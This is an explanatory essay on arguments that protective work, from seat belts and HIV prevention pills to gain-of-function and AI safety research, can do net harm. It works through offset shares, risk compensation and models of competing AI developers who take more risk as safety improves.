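# Arguments that a whole field of risk reduction does net harm, and what evidence has settled them

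## What it means to say that a protective field does net harm

A sign-reversal argument is an argument that something meant to reduce a harm increases it on balance, so its effect has the opposite sign from the one intended. People have made such arguments about poor relief, flood dams and food additives. They have also made them about whole fields that aim to reduce a danger, such as car safety, vaccination, research on dangerous pathogens and research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

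The United States began to require seat belts and other protective equipment in new cars in the late 1960s. Critics objected that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in a 1975 study that this had cancelled the safety benefit.

The dispute over vaccines concerns infections whose risk depends partly on people's behavior. One example is human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Opponents of vaccinating adolescents against it have argued that vaccination encourages earlier or less careful sex, and so spreads infections that the vaccine does not prevent.

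Some virologists do gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. They hope to learn which natural changes would let a virus spread among people, in time to prepare for it. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from the laboratory and start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control. Some critics hold that it also makes these systems more capable, and that companies therefore build dangerous systems sooner.

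These critics all weigh the harm that protection prevents against the harm that comes from having it or from the work that produces it, and they conclude that protection causes at least as much harm as it prevents. Peltzman judged the two to be about equal. Critics who make a sign-reversal argument conclude that protection causes more harm than it prevents.

### Direct effects, indirect effects and the offset share

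The direct effect of a protective measure is the harm it prevents if nobody changes their behaviour because of it. For seat belts, this is the deaths they prevent if everyone drives as before. The indirect effect is the harm or benefit that comes from how people, firms or states respond to the measure, or from the protective work itself.

The offset share is the fraction of a measure's direct benefit that its indirect effects cancel. If the measure directly prevents D deaths and indirectly causes H deaths, the offset share is s = H/D, and the net number of deaths prevented is D − H = D(1 − s). The measure does net harm when s exceeds 100%. Suppose a seat belt law would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if people drove as they did before. If the law leads to riskier driving that causes 300 deaths a year, the offset share is 30% and the law still saves 700 people a year. If the riskier driving causes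 1,200 deaths a year, the offset share is 120% and 200 more people die each year than without the law.

Whether a measure does net harm can depend on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Workers who strip asbestos out of buildings risk injury, and critics have counted that risk against the cleanup. But Wiener (1998) points out in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* that most of those workers would otherwise have done other jobs that also carry risks, so only the difference in risk belongs in H.

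Indirect effects can also be good. In 2002 Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, complained that American regulators, judges and scholars who studied the side effects of regulation looked only for harmful ones. A stricter limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, adopted to clean the air, also reduced accidental deaths and suicides from the gas. In such a case H is negative, and the measure does more good than its direct effect alone. An analyst who looks only for harmful side effects will overstate the offset share when there are also good ones.

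### Less benefit, no benefit, and harm

Three claims about a protective measure often pass for one another.

| Claim | Offset share | Deaths prevented, if the direct effect is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is smaller than advertised | Between 0% and 100% | Fewer than 100, but more than none |
| The benefit is zero | 100% | None |
| The result is net harm | Above 100% | Less than none: the measure adds deaths |

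The evidence each one needs is very different. An observation that drivers go a little faster once they wear belts supports the claim in the top row and does nothing, alone, for the one at the bottom. Peltzman's 1975 claim belongs in the middle row, though people often cite it as if he had argued that car safety rules kill. (The ratio fails where the direct effect is zero, as with a drug that does not work. Any harmful side effect is then net harm.)

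The economist Albert Hirschman drew a related distinction in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of objections to reform. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture presenting a draft of the book's first chapter, named three theses. Perversity is the claim that a reform pushes society in the opposite direction from the one intended. Futility is the claim that the reform leaves deeper structures unchanged. Jeopardy is the claim that a reform, however desirable in itself, endangers something already won. Opponents of a wider franchise, for instance, warned that it would threaten individual liberty.

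Futility corresponds to the middle row of the table and perversity to the bottom one. Jeopardy is a different sort of objection, because the harm falls on some other good. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* (Bavli 2023) reviews a similar division that public health researchers make. An intervention has a paradoxical effect if it increases the harm it was meant to prevent, and a harmful externality if it increases a different one. For example, an opioid that relieves pain but causes addiction has a harmful externality. The distinction matters because computing an offset share requires a common unit. Deaths can often serve as that unit, but where the direct benefit is fewer cancers and the alleged harm is more gonorrhoea, someone has to decide how many cases of gonorrhoea equal one case of cancer. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the net effect is harmful.

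A programme can also have different effects on different outcomes. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* gives the example of a British trial that found a school improvement scheme, Achievement for All, had no effect on attendance but harmed progress in reading.

### Hirschman's warning and its limits

Hirschman thought that critics allege perversity far more often than it occurs, partly because it is flattering to see through a plan that has fooled everyone else. He also argued that a perverse outcome is only the extreme kind of unintended consequence. Some side effects are welcome, and some measures have almost none. For example, people do not blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. Even when a side effect works against a measure's purpose, Hirschman held, typically "some positive margin survives the onslaught of the negative side effect".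 He granted that seat belts might make some drivers less vigilant and cause some accidents, but thought it quite unlikely that fatal accidents would rise in total. In the terms used above, he expected offset shares to lie mostly between 0% and 100%.

Hirschman had checked at least one case himself. Most local accounts described a 1936 Colombian land reform as wholly perverse, because landowners evicted their tenants before the tenants could become owners. After going through the historical record, he concluded that critics had defamed the law and that it had achieved a good deal.

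Still, Hirschman did not deny that perverse effects happen, and in a later essay for The American Prospect he advised reformers to take the objection seriously. The essay describes a memorandum on a plan to collect child support directly from fathers' wages. The memorandum listed every evasion its writers could think of, from working for cash to taking a new identity in another state. Hirschman commented that imagining such reactions reveals very little about how often they will occur.

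A dispute over ozone shows the difference between a possible side effect and one large enough to matter. Opponents of stricter US limits on ground-level ozone argued that the gas screens out ultraviolet light, so reducing it would cause more cataracts and skin cancer. In 1999 a federal appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider this possible harm. The agency concluded that the added harm was negligible compared with the health benefits. Rascoff and Revesz note that two economists thought the agency had given the scientific evidence too little weight.

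Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, surveyed newer disputes and reached much the same view as Hirschman, that evidence sometimes supports the three theses but people often assert them without any. Sunstein has an interest in the matter because he co-wrote the best-known book in favour of "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without forcing them, but he concedes that a few nudges worsen the problem they address. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes have argued that automatic enrolment in American pension plans often does this. More workers join, but many stay at a default contribution of 3% when they would have chosen a higher rate themselves, and total saving can fall.

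Hirschman's presumption against perversity rests heavily on his argument that governments make policy in small steps and learn from each, so a measure that backfires stands a good chance of being noticed and corrected. This describes road safety well, but not dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) explains that such events are too rare to learn from and too destructive for anyone to wait for the lesson. Hirschman's reason for optimism is therefore largely missing for the worst outcomes feared from pathogens or AI. This doesn't make perversity likely there, but it does mean that a mistake in either direction could go uncorrected.

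### One measure, a little more of it, or the whole field

"Airbags do harm" might refer to a particular airbag, to adding more airbags, or to the whole enterprise of making cars safer. One of these can do net harm while another does net good.

Wiener cites figures that the US road safety regulator published in 1997. Since the 1980s, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Deaths came to about 3% of the lives saved overall, and about 20% on the passenger side. Wiener describes the devices as saving adults and killing children. If few of the 164 were children, as that implies, airbags did net harm to children in the front seat even though they did a great deal of good overall. The right response was to keep airbags and reduce the danger to children. Wiener reports that children moved to the back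 seat and manufacturers developed airbags that adjust to the person in front of them.

The marginal effect of protective work, meaning the effect of adding a little more, can likewise differ from the effect of the whole. Suppose x units of work prevent 30x − x² deaths, so that each unit helps less than the one before, while every unit causes 10 deaths. At twelve units the field prevents 216 deaths and causes 120, a net gain of 96 lives. A thirteenth unit would prevent only 5 more deaths and cause 10. The field should therefore stop growing, but it is still better than no field at all. Every unit past the tenth does net harm, yet the field as a whole does net good until it reaches twenty units.

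Conversely, another year of work in a field may be worth funding even if the field has done net harm so far. Its early discoveries may have brought a danger closer, but stopping now would not undo them.

Claims about a whole field are also the hardest to test. In 1998, Wiener was almost sure that three decades of health, safety and environmental regulation had done more good than harm. He added that this was difficult to show, because good data were scarce and it would require a comparison with a hypothetical history of different regulation.

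### How protection could backfire

The mechanisms that critics propose fall into four groups.

Protected people may take more risk, a response called risk compensation. Economists call it the Peltzman effect when the protection comes from a safety rule. According to a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, people return to a target level of risk after any improvement, which would put the offset share near 100% for every measure. The behaviour need not be deliberate. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, whose work Rascoff and Revesz discuss, wrote of a "lulling effect" in which parents who trust a child-resistant cap may leave the aspirin within reach. In 1942 the geographer Gilbert White argued that dams had encouraged people to settle on flood plains, and that more of them died as a result.

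Protective work can also create a hazard of its own, even if nobody becomes less careful. A virus that escapes from a laboratory studying it would be one example. Injuries caused by medical treatment, which doctors call iatrogenic, are another. Wiener reports that a Harvard group examined more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found that care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays, and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. That is a large number, roughly one death for every 200 stays, but to tell whether the care did net harm, someone would have to estimate how many of those 200 patients would have died without treatment.

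Some critics worry that protective work can advance the danger it is meant to reduce, even when nothing goes wrong. A laboratory that never has a leak might still publish a method that others could use to make a virus more contagious. Critics who say that AI safety research speeds up AI capabilities are making the same kind of argument, since the research may add more to the danger the better it succeeds.

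Finally, protection may put careful producers at a disadvantage. Rules that make nuclear power safer also make it more expensive, and Rascoff and Revesz note that this might push electricity companies towards other risky ways of producing energy. In a competitive industry, a firm that holds back a dangerous product may lose its customers to a less scrupulous rival that sells it.

Another argument is that a costly regulation might kill some people by making them poorer, since richer people live longer. Ralph Keeney, a prominent advocate of this reasoning, estimated that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost (about $14.7 million in 1999 dollars) might cause one death. At that rate, a rule costing $29.4 million for each life it directly saves would have an offset share of 200%. But Keeney assumed that income causes the difference in death rates, and Rascoff and Revesz object that he did not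 explain why it would. The argument would also apply to any public spending, so it is not an objection to protective work in particular.

### When a conclusion is robust

Estimates of D and H are always uncertain. A conclusion about the sign of the net effect is robust if it holds across the plausible range of every uncertain quantity. Suppose a measure directly prevents between 80 and 120 deaths and indirectly causes between 20 and 60. Even the least favourable combination gives an offset share of 60/80, or 75%, so the conclusion that the measure does net good is robust. If the measure could indirectly cause as many as 150 deaths, the share ranges from 17% to 188%. Neither its defenders nor its critics then have a robust case, even if the middle of the range favours one of them.

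The test depends on including all plausible values, because an analyst can make any conclusion look robust by leaving out those that contradict it. Accident records can narrow the range a good deal, but plausible estimates for a pandemic that has not happened may differ by several powers of ten. A single best guess is then a weak guide to whether the field does net harm.

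## How much riskier people must become before protection backfires

Economists explain risk compensation by comparing it to shopping, where people generally buy more of something when its price falls. Driving faster gets people there sooner but raises their chance of injury. A seat belt makes crashes less harmful, so by the same reasoning a sensible driver would go a little faster with a belt than without one.

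Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, give a simple version of the model that Peltzman developed in 1975. A driver with income Y chooses a speed s, which has a value V(s), and decides whether to pay a price p for an airbag. Driving at that speed carries a probability P of an accident with injury, which would cost the driver L. The driver makes the choices that give the highest value of

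Y + V(s) − P × L − p

The airbag lowers L. Its owner could keep to the old speed and get all the extra safety, speed up a little and keep some of it, speed up until the danger is as high as before, or drive even faster than that. The model allows all of these choices, and Winston and colleagues conclude that only data can show which of them drivers make.

Suppose a seat belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, and the danger of a crash rises with the fourth power of speed, so that driving 10% faster raises it by 46%. A commuter who values speed only for the time it saves chooses the speed s that minimises w/s + (1 − 0.45)kLs⁴, where w is the value of time, k scales the danger and L is the loss from dying. With the belt, the commuter drives about 13% faster, and the chance of death falls by 11% instead of 45%. A thrill-seeker enjoys each extra kilometre per hour as much as the last,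 so the benefit of speed is ws instead. The thrill-seeker drives 22% faster with the belt and becomes 22% more likely to die. The belt, the road and the loss from dying are the same for both drivers, so the whole difference comes from why they value speed.

Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, built a more general model of this kind and derived the exact conditions under which riskier behaviour more than cancels the benefit of a safety policy. In this model, people who are more averse to risk offset a larger share of the benefit.

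In an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but said that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans does not accept it. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), on the site Science Serving Society, he finds it implausible that people who wait for a slow lift and walk slowly to their cars would then risk death to save seconds when they drive. He also mentions a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no destination and were just driving around in the air conditioning. This is a good objection to treating saved time as the only motive. It is a weaker objection to the general model, because V(s) can also stand for pleasure or comfort, and drivers can respond to incentives without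 calculating. But if V(s) can stand for anything, the model predicts very little about how much faster people will drive.

### Risk homeostasis

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept.

*Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares the theory to a thermostat. People compare the risk they perceive with their target level and become more or less careful until the two match. Opening a window cools a heated room for a while, but only a new thermostat setting changes the temperature for good. Under the theory, better brakes or wider roads cannot lower the accident rate for long. Only measures that change how much risk people want, such as rewarding workers who avoid accidents, can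 do that.

The encyclopaedia illustrates this with an imaginary cigarette half as deadly as the usual kind. Smokers respond by smoking twice as much, so each smoker's risk stays the same. People who would otherwise have quit or never started also smoke the new cigarette, so deaths from smoking go up. People then cut down on other unhealthy habits, and the total death rate from the way people live hardly changes. Wilde's prediction for roads concerns accidents per hour of travel or per head of population, so accidents per kilometre can still fall a long way if people use safer roads to go further and faster.

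In the economic model, an offset share of exactly 100% would be a coincidence. It happens for a driver between the commuter and the thrill-seeker, to whom each 1% increase in speed is worth the same amount. In risk homeostasis theory, this special case is a general law. But in that theory, people set their target level of risk by weighing the benefits of risky behaviour against its costs. A belt changes how much speed a driver can get for a given risk, so there is no obvious reason for the target to stay the same.

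Critics have also questioned how people could keep to such a target, since few would notice that their chance of dying on a trip had dropped from, say, one in five million to one in nine million. Evans thinks the prospect of a $20 fine does more to hold speeds down than the danger of death. Defenders of the theory reply that people correct their mistakes as they learn about accidents. Their best example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend once drivers discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people react to a conspicuous change, but it doesn't show that they react to small changes in the death rate. Evans knew of no safety improvement invisible to drivers, such as a protective beam inside a car door, that had produced a measurable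 response.

The theory also needs a way to measure the target other than counting accidents. Otherwise, whenever deaths fall after a new rule, the theory's defenders can say that the target must have fallen too. For example, the encyclopaedia entry maintains that traffic accidents per head did not trend downwards over the twentieth century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when people supposedly accept less risk. Perhaps they do, since someone without a job has less reason to hurry. But without a separate measure of the target, defenders could make a similar allowance for almost any improvement.

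Compensation might also occur in behavior that a study doesn't measure. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor list three forms it could take in *Risk homeostasis theory*: people may behave differently within an activity, switch to another means of transport, or change whether they expose themselves to the risk. A study that finds no change in driving speed therefore rules out only part of the theory.

Where the theory makes a definite prediction, the evidence contradicts it. Evans reports that American traffic deaths per kilometre were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Even if traffic moved twice as fast by 1988, the risk per hour would still have fallen by about four fifths. Evans also compared the effects of 24 changes to traffic systems with what engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour. The results ranged from more safety than expected to less safety than before, and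 changes in behaviour fully cancelled the expected effect in only some cases.

### The break-even point

Suppose there are N crashes a year and each causes a death with probability q, so that Nq people die. Protection cuts q by a fraction e. People then take more risk, and the number of crashes rises by a fraction c. Deaths become N(1 + c) × q(1 − e), which means that they change by the factor

(1 − e)(1 + c)

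Deaths increase if this factor is greater than 1, which happens when c is greater than e/(1 − e). For a belt that prevents 45% of deaths in crashes, the threshold is 0.45/0.55, so crashes must rise by about 82% before the belt does net harm. If the protection prevents 90% of deaths, crashes must rise by 900%, to ten times the old number. The imaginary cigarette, half as deadly and smoked twice as much, is exactly at the threshold. The threshold rises so steeply because the protection also works in the extra crashes.

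The same quantities give the offset share, which is the fraction of the benefit lost to riskier behavior. Protection directly prevents eNq deaths, and the extra crashes cause c(1 − e)Nq deaths, so the share is c(1 − e)/e. If a 45% effective belt leads to 20% more crashes, it loses only 24% of its benefit. Evans put the loss for belt laws at 10% at most, which would correspond to about 8% more crashes.

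The threshold for a single device can differ between injuries and deaths. Winston and colleagues cite early estimates by US government engineers that airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20% and the chance of death by up to 40%. At those values, crashes would have to rise by more than 25% before injuries increased, and by more than about 67% before deaths did. If crashes rose by 40%, injuries would be 12% higher than without airbags and deaths 16% lower, so a critic who counted injuries and a defender who counted deaths could both be right.

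Health researchers use the same arithmetic for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), pills that people without HIV take to avoid infection. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* considers a case in which the pills prevent 64% of infections but riskier sex raises exposure by 20%. Infections would then fall to 43.2% of their original level (36% × 120%). The 20% was an arbitrary assumption, but exposure would have to rise by 178% to cancel the benefit.

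Sometimes behaviour cannot change enough for protection to backfire. *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?*, a modelling study of sex workers in Hillbrow, South Africa, points out that PrEP always reduces a woman's HIV risk if she takes it regularly enough for it to protect her better than condoms would. Suppose condoms prevent 80% of infections and the pills prevent 90%. Giving up condoms altogether would raise a woman's risk fivefold, but the pills would cut that by 90%, leaving her with half her original risk. However, the pills do not prevent other sexually transmitted infections, and if those become more common, PrEP can only make up for a smaller drop in condom use.

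The increase in risk needed to cancel out a pill's protection depends on which users take more risk. If half the users take the pill reliably and get 90% protection, while the other half mostly forget it and get none, the average protection is 45%. If only the reliable users take more risk, their exposure has to rise tenfold before infections increase overall. If only the forgetful ones do, a 90% rise is enough. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation*, which simulated the use of HIV-prevention pills (PrEP) among American men who have sex with men, shows the same pattern. When users who took the pills poorly also became less careful, new infections rose above their starting level once compensation reached 60%, on a scale where 100% was complete. When only users with moderate or high adherence became less careful, PrEP still prevented about a third of infections.

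### Pedestrians and other unprotected people

A driver's belt does nothing for a pedestrian. Let b be the share of deaths, before the measure, among people it does not protect. Their deaths rise by the factor 1 + c, while deaths among protected people change by (1 + c)(1 − e) as before. Added together, total deaths change by

(1 + c)(1 − e(1 − b))

If pedestrians and other unprotected people make up a fifth of deaths, and seat belts prevent 45% of the other deaths, total deaths fall to 64% of their earlier level when the number of crashes stays the same. Crashes then need to rise by only about 56% before total deaths increase.

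| Deaths in crashes that the protection prevents | Rise in crashes needed for net harm, if it protects everyone at risk | The same, if a fifth of deaths are among unprotected people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 45% | 82% | 56% |
| 90% | 900% | 257% |
| 100% | No rise is large enough | 400% |

Deaths among unprotected people matter most when the protection is very good. Even a device that prevented every driver death would increase total deaths if it led to more than five times as many crashes, because other people would die in them.

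A measure can therefore make every driver safer and still do net harm. Suppose all drivers in a country are like the commuter, and 80 drivers and 20 pedestrians die there each year. With belts, everyone drives 13% faster and the danger of a crash rises by 61%. Driver deaths fall to 71, but pedestrian deaths rise to 32, so total deaths rise from 100 to 103. The commuter didn't count the danger to pedestrians because it falls on other people.

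Researchers can use the same arithmetic to detect compensation. Suppose everyone starts wearing belts and deaths inside cars fall by 30% rather than the predicted 45%. Drivers may have become less careful, raising crashes by 27%, or belts may prevent only 30% of deaths in real traffic. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from deaths inside cars alone, but they can also look at pedestrian deaths, which don't depend on how well belts work. If crashes rose by 27%, pedestrian deaths should have risen by about 27% too.

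Peltzman concluded in 1975 that additional deaths outside the car had offset the effect of regulation on deaths inside it, according to the abstract of *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, later found no significant support for compensation. A test that uses pedestrian deaths needs a good comparison, because those deaths also change for unrelated reasons, such as people walking less. It will also miss compensation that endangers only the protected person.

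Checking whether pedestrian deaths rise is also a valid test of compensation only for some devices. *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (Traynor, 2003) presents a model in which people always compensate for a safety device by taking more risks. In the model, devices that make an accident less harmful to the user, such as seat belts, increase the harm to other people, while devices that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, reduce it. A fall in pedestrian deaths after brakes improve would therefore not be evidence that drivers had stayed equally careful.

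### When people respond strongly

People have to notice protection before they can respond to it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* observes that better brakes encourage drivers to go faster, while shatterproof windscreens do not. According to Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, drivers also need both a motive to change what they do and some ability to change it. A motorist can use better brakes to travel faster, but a bus passenger cannot. Finally, the extra risk has to bring a reward.

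An experiment that Evans ran with Robert Herman in the 1970s met all of these conditions. Drivers waited at a crossing on a private road and judged the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters sometimes restricted the waiting car's acceleration. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety, but they accepted shorter gaps, which used up 0.37 seconds of it and so offset about 74% of the benefit.

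A study of vaccination against Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, had a very different result. Brewer's *Will HPV vaccination cause sexual disinhibition?* reports that vaccinated people felt much less at risk, but only one of their five other precautions declined, and only slightly. That precaution was wearing light-coloured clothes, which make ticks easier to spot, and vaccinated people still did so about as often as unvaccinated people. One plausible reason is that people gain little by giving up such precautions. A company racing a rival to market has far more to gain from taking an extra risk, and theorists have modelled such races between AI developers.

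Evans also distinguishes devices that make a crash less likely, which drivers respond to readily, from those that only make it less deadly. There is little sign that drivers respond to the second kind, presumably because death seems too remote to affect how they drive. If so, the pedestrian test is more useful for belts and airbags, which should provoke little compensation, than for brakes, which should provoke a lot.

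People who misjudge a risk can end up taking more of it than they would if they were well informed. W. Kip Viscusi, using a model close to Peltzman's, thought it hard for a safety measure to raise a person's own expected losses, but conceivable if people misjudge the probabilities. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2011), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, worked out how this could happen if people judge very low and very high risks fairly accurately but underestimate those in the middle. Hikers on a path that looks treacherous may walk so carefully that their risk is low, and they judge it correctly. With a handrail they walk faster, which raises their risk into the range they underestimate, and they may have more accidents than they had without it.

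Painted pedestrian crossings may be a real case of protection backfiring. Evans describes a five-year study in which drivers hit 177 pedestrians on 400 marked crossings and 31 on 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the risk to each pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safe while drivers took no more care than before. The comparison would be misleading, however, if the marked crossings were in places that were already more dangerous.

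### When the protective work creates a new hazard

So far, something has always limited the harm from riskier behavior. Seat belts still protect people in the extra crashes, and drivers have a reason not to go too fast because they endanger themselves as well as others. Neither limit applies when protective work creates a new hazard.

Suppose a danger kills N people a year on average and the work prevents a fraction e of those deaths. The work also has a probability p each year of causing an accident that kills M people. Expected annual deaths change from N to (1 − e)N + pM, so the work does net harm when pM is greater than eN. M does not depend on N, and the protection may not work against the new hazard, so the offset share, pM/(eN), has no upper limit.

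If natural pandemics have a 1% chance of occurring each year and kill 10 million people when they do, they cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose a laboratory's research prevents 1% of those deaths, or 1,000 a year. If a virus that escaped from the laboratory would also kill 10 million, the research breaks even when the annual chance of such an escape is one in 10,000. At one in 1,000, the offset share is 1,000%. A 45% effective seat belt would reach that share only if crashes became about nine times as frequent, which everyone would notice. The laboratory, by contrast, might go decades without an escape. Even with a 1% annual chance of one, a hundred times the break-even rate, it would have an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without any.

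## Models in which safer technology leads competing developers to take more risk

Developers racing to build a powerful technology have more to gain from taking extra risks than drivers do, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on others. Economists and political scientists have therefore modelled what competing developers do when someone finds a way to make their technology safer. Most of these researchers have AI in mind.

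### Rivals who choose what to deploy

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analyse two states that compete over a technology that matters for their security. Deploying it creates risks for everyone, such as the accidental escalation of a crisis. A state that waits can learn to reduce these risks, but its rival may get ahead in the meantime. One state, the leader, has better technology than the other, the laggard.

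A laggard state will not deploy a risky technology before it has caught up if it is weak or its rivalry with the leader is only moderate. If the two states are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, presumably because it no longer needs to gamble.

A safety advance makes each version of the technology less dangerous, but it may also make it worthwhile to deploy a version that both states had thought too risky. Stafford and colleagues conclude that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, this shift to riskier versions will reduce or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

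*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a related model. Each company chooses a point on a curve that shows how safe its AI system can be at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company can make its system safer at the same performance or more capable at the same level of risk. Competition pushes companies toward more capability, so deployed systems may be as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

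Total risk rises in some versions of this model, but only if the breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, considers such a rise highly unlikely in practice. A breakthrough that makes modest systems safer but does little for the most capable ones reduces risk in the model because it gives companies less reason to pursue higher performance.

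### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single developer, who chooses how capable a system to build. Call its capability C and the state of safety knowledge S, and let the chance of avoiding a catastrophe be e^(−C/S). The developer values a catastrophe at 0, life without AI at 1, and life with a system of capability C at C + 1. The best choice is the one with the highest value of

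e^(−C/S) × (C + 1)

A small increase in capability lowers the first term at a proportional rate of 1/S and raises the second at a proportional rate of 1/(C + 1). The developer stops adding capability when these rates are equal, at C = S − 1.

| Safety knowledge (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if C cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
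| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 31% |
| 16 | 15 | 61% | 17% |

If S rose from 2 to 4 and the developer changed nothing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 39% to 22%. Because the developer responds by taking more risk, the chance rises to 53% instead, an offset share of about 178%. This response is still rational for the developer, whose expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that life without AI is better than a catastrophe, so the developer has something to lose. If the developer thought the two equally bad, the risk would be 63% at every level of safety knowledge. The second is that more capability is always worth having. In the last column, capability is capped at 3, and once the developer reaches that cap, further safety work reduces the risk. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous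 as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

Competition can create danger even when a lone developer would take almost no risk. Suppose two developers split a prize worth 1 in proportion to their capabilities, C₁ and C₂. Survival is worth another 1 to each, and its probability is e^(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), where S is the level of safety knowledge. Without a rival, either could win the whole prize with a very weak system. With one, each chooses a capability of S/6, and the chance of catastrophe is 28% for any value of S. When safety knowledge doubles, both developers double their capability, so their shares of the prize and the risk of catastrophe stay the same. If capability cannot exceed 10, they reach the limit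 when S is 60. Doubling S to 120 then cuts the risk from 28% to 15%. Modeling Cooperation's app shows the same pattern, in which small safety advances have no effect until companies reach the highest performance they can practically achieve.

### Developers who are not holding back

A developer can respond to safer technology by taking more risk only if it was holding back for the sake of safety. A company that already builds the most capable system it can, as fast as it can, cannot take more risk, so safety work keeps its full benefit. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety. The group's model leaves out one exception. If safer methods encourage researchers to develop technologies that raise the limit on performance, even a company already at that limit can build more capable systems and take more risk.

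Theorists disagree about whether danger makes developers hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every player. The risk therefore cancels out when each player decides whether to deploy before the others, and it does not slow the race, however large the catastrophe would be. If that is right, making the technology safer should not speed up the race either.

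*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which danger can slow developers down. Two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once either passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race at full speed if the risk above the threshold is low and pace themselves if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

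In this model, the effect of a safety advance depends on what it changes. Let G be the yearly growth in profits when both firms race, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the yearly risk above the threshold is constant, pacing is at least as profitable for both firms as racing when that risk is at least

(1 − g) × G

With G at 10% and safety progress at half of top speed, the break-even risk is 5% a year. A technique that cuts the risk of racing from 6% to 4% would therefore make racing more profitable, and firms that had been holding back and facing no risk might then face a 4% risk every year. Research that speeds up safety progress discourages racing, because it lets the firms grow faster without danger. If safety progress reaches 80% of top speed, the break-even risk falls to 2%. Even then, the firms may race, since each may expect the other to.

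Fudenberg and Koh wrote their paper after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American AI firms voiced support. If companies slow down for this reason, they will be safer, but they will also have room to speed up again when safety improves. The objection that safety work leads to more risk-taking would then apply more to them than to companies already at full speed.

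### Deploying a system that society would refuse

Another argument needs no gradual trade-off between safety and performance. It concerns a single decision, whether to deploy a dangerous system, and has four premises:

1. A developer deploys a system once its risk falls below the level the developer will accept.
2. Developers accept more risk than society should, because they get much of the benefit and bear only part of the harm.
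3. Safety research brings the risk below the developer's limit, but not below society's.
4. Without the research, nobody would deploy the system.

If all four are true, the research turns a danger that nobody would have faced into one that everybody faces.

Theoretical models give the second premise good support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories, each of which considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early even when maximising their joint profit would align their interests with society's.

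The fourth premise is much weaker. Suppose research reduces a system's chance of causing a catastrophe from 30% to 8%. The developer accepts any risk below 10%, while society would accept at most 1%. If nobody would have deployed the original system, the research raises the risk from zero to 8%. If somebody would have deployed it anyway, the research lowers the risk from 30% to 8%. Overall, the research does harm only if the chance that somebody, whether the same developer or a rival willing to accept more risk, would have deployed the original system is below 8/30, or about 27%.

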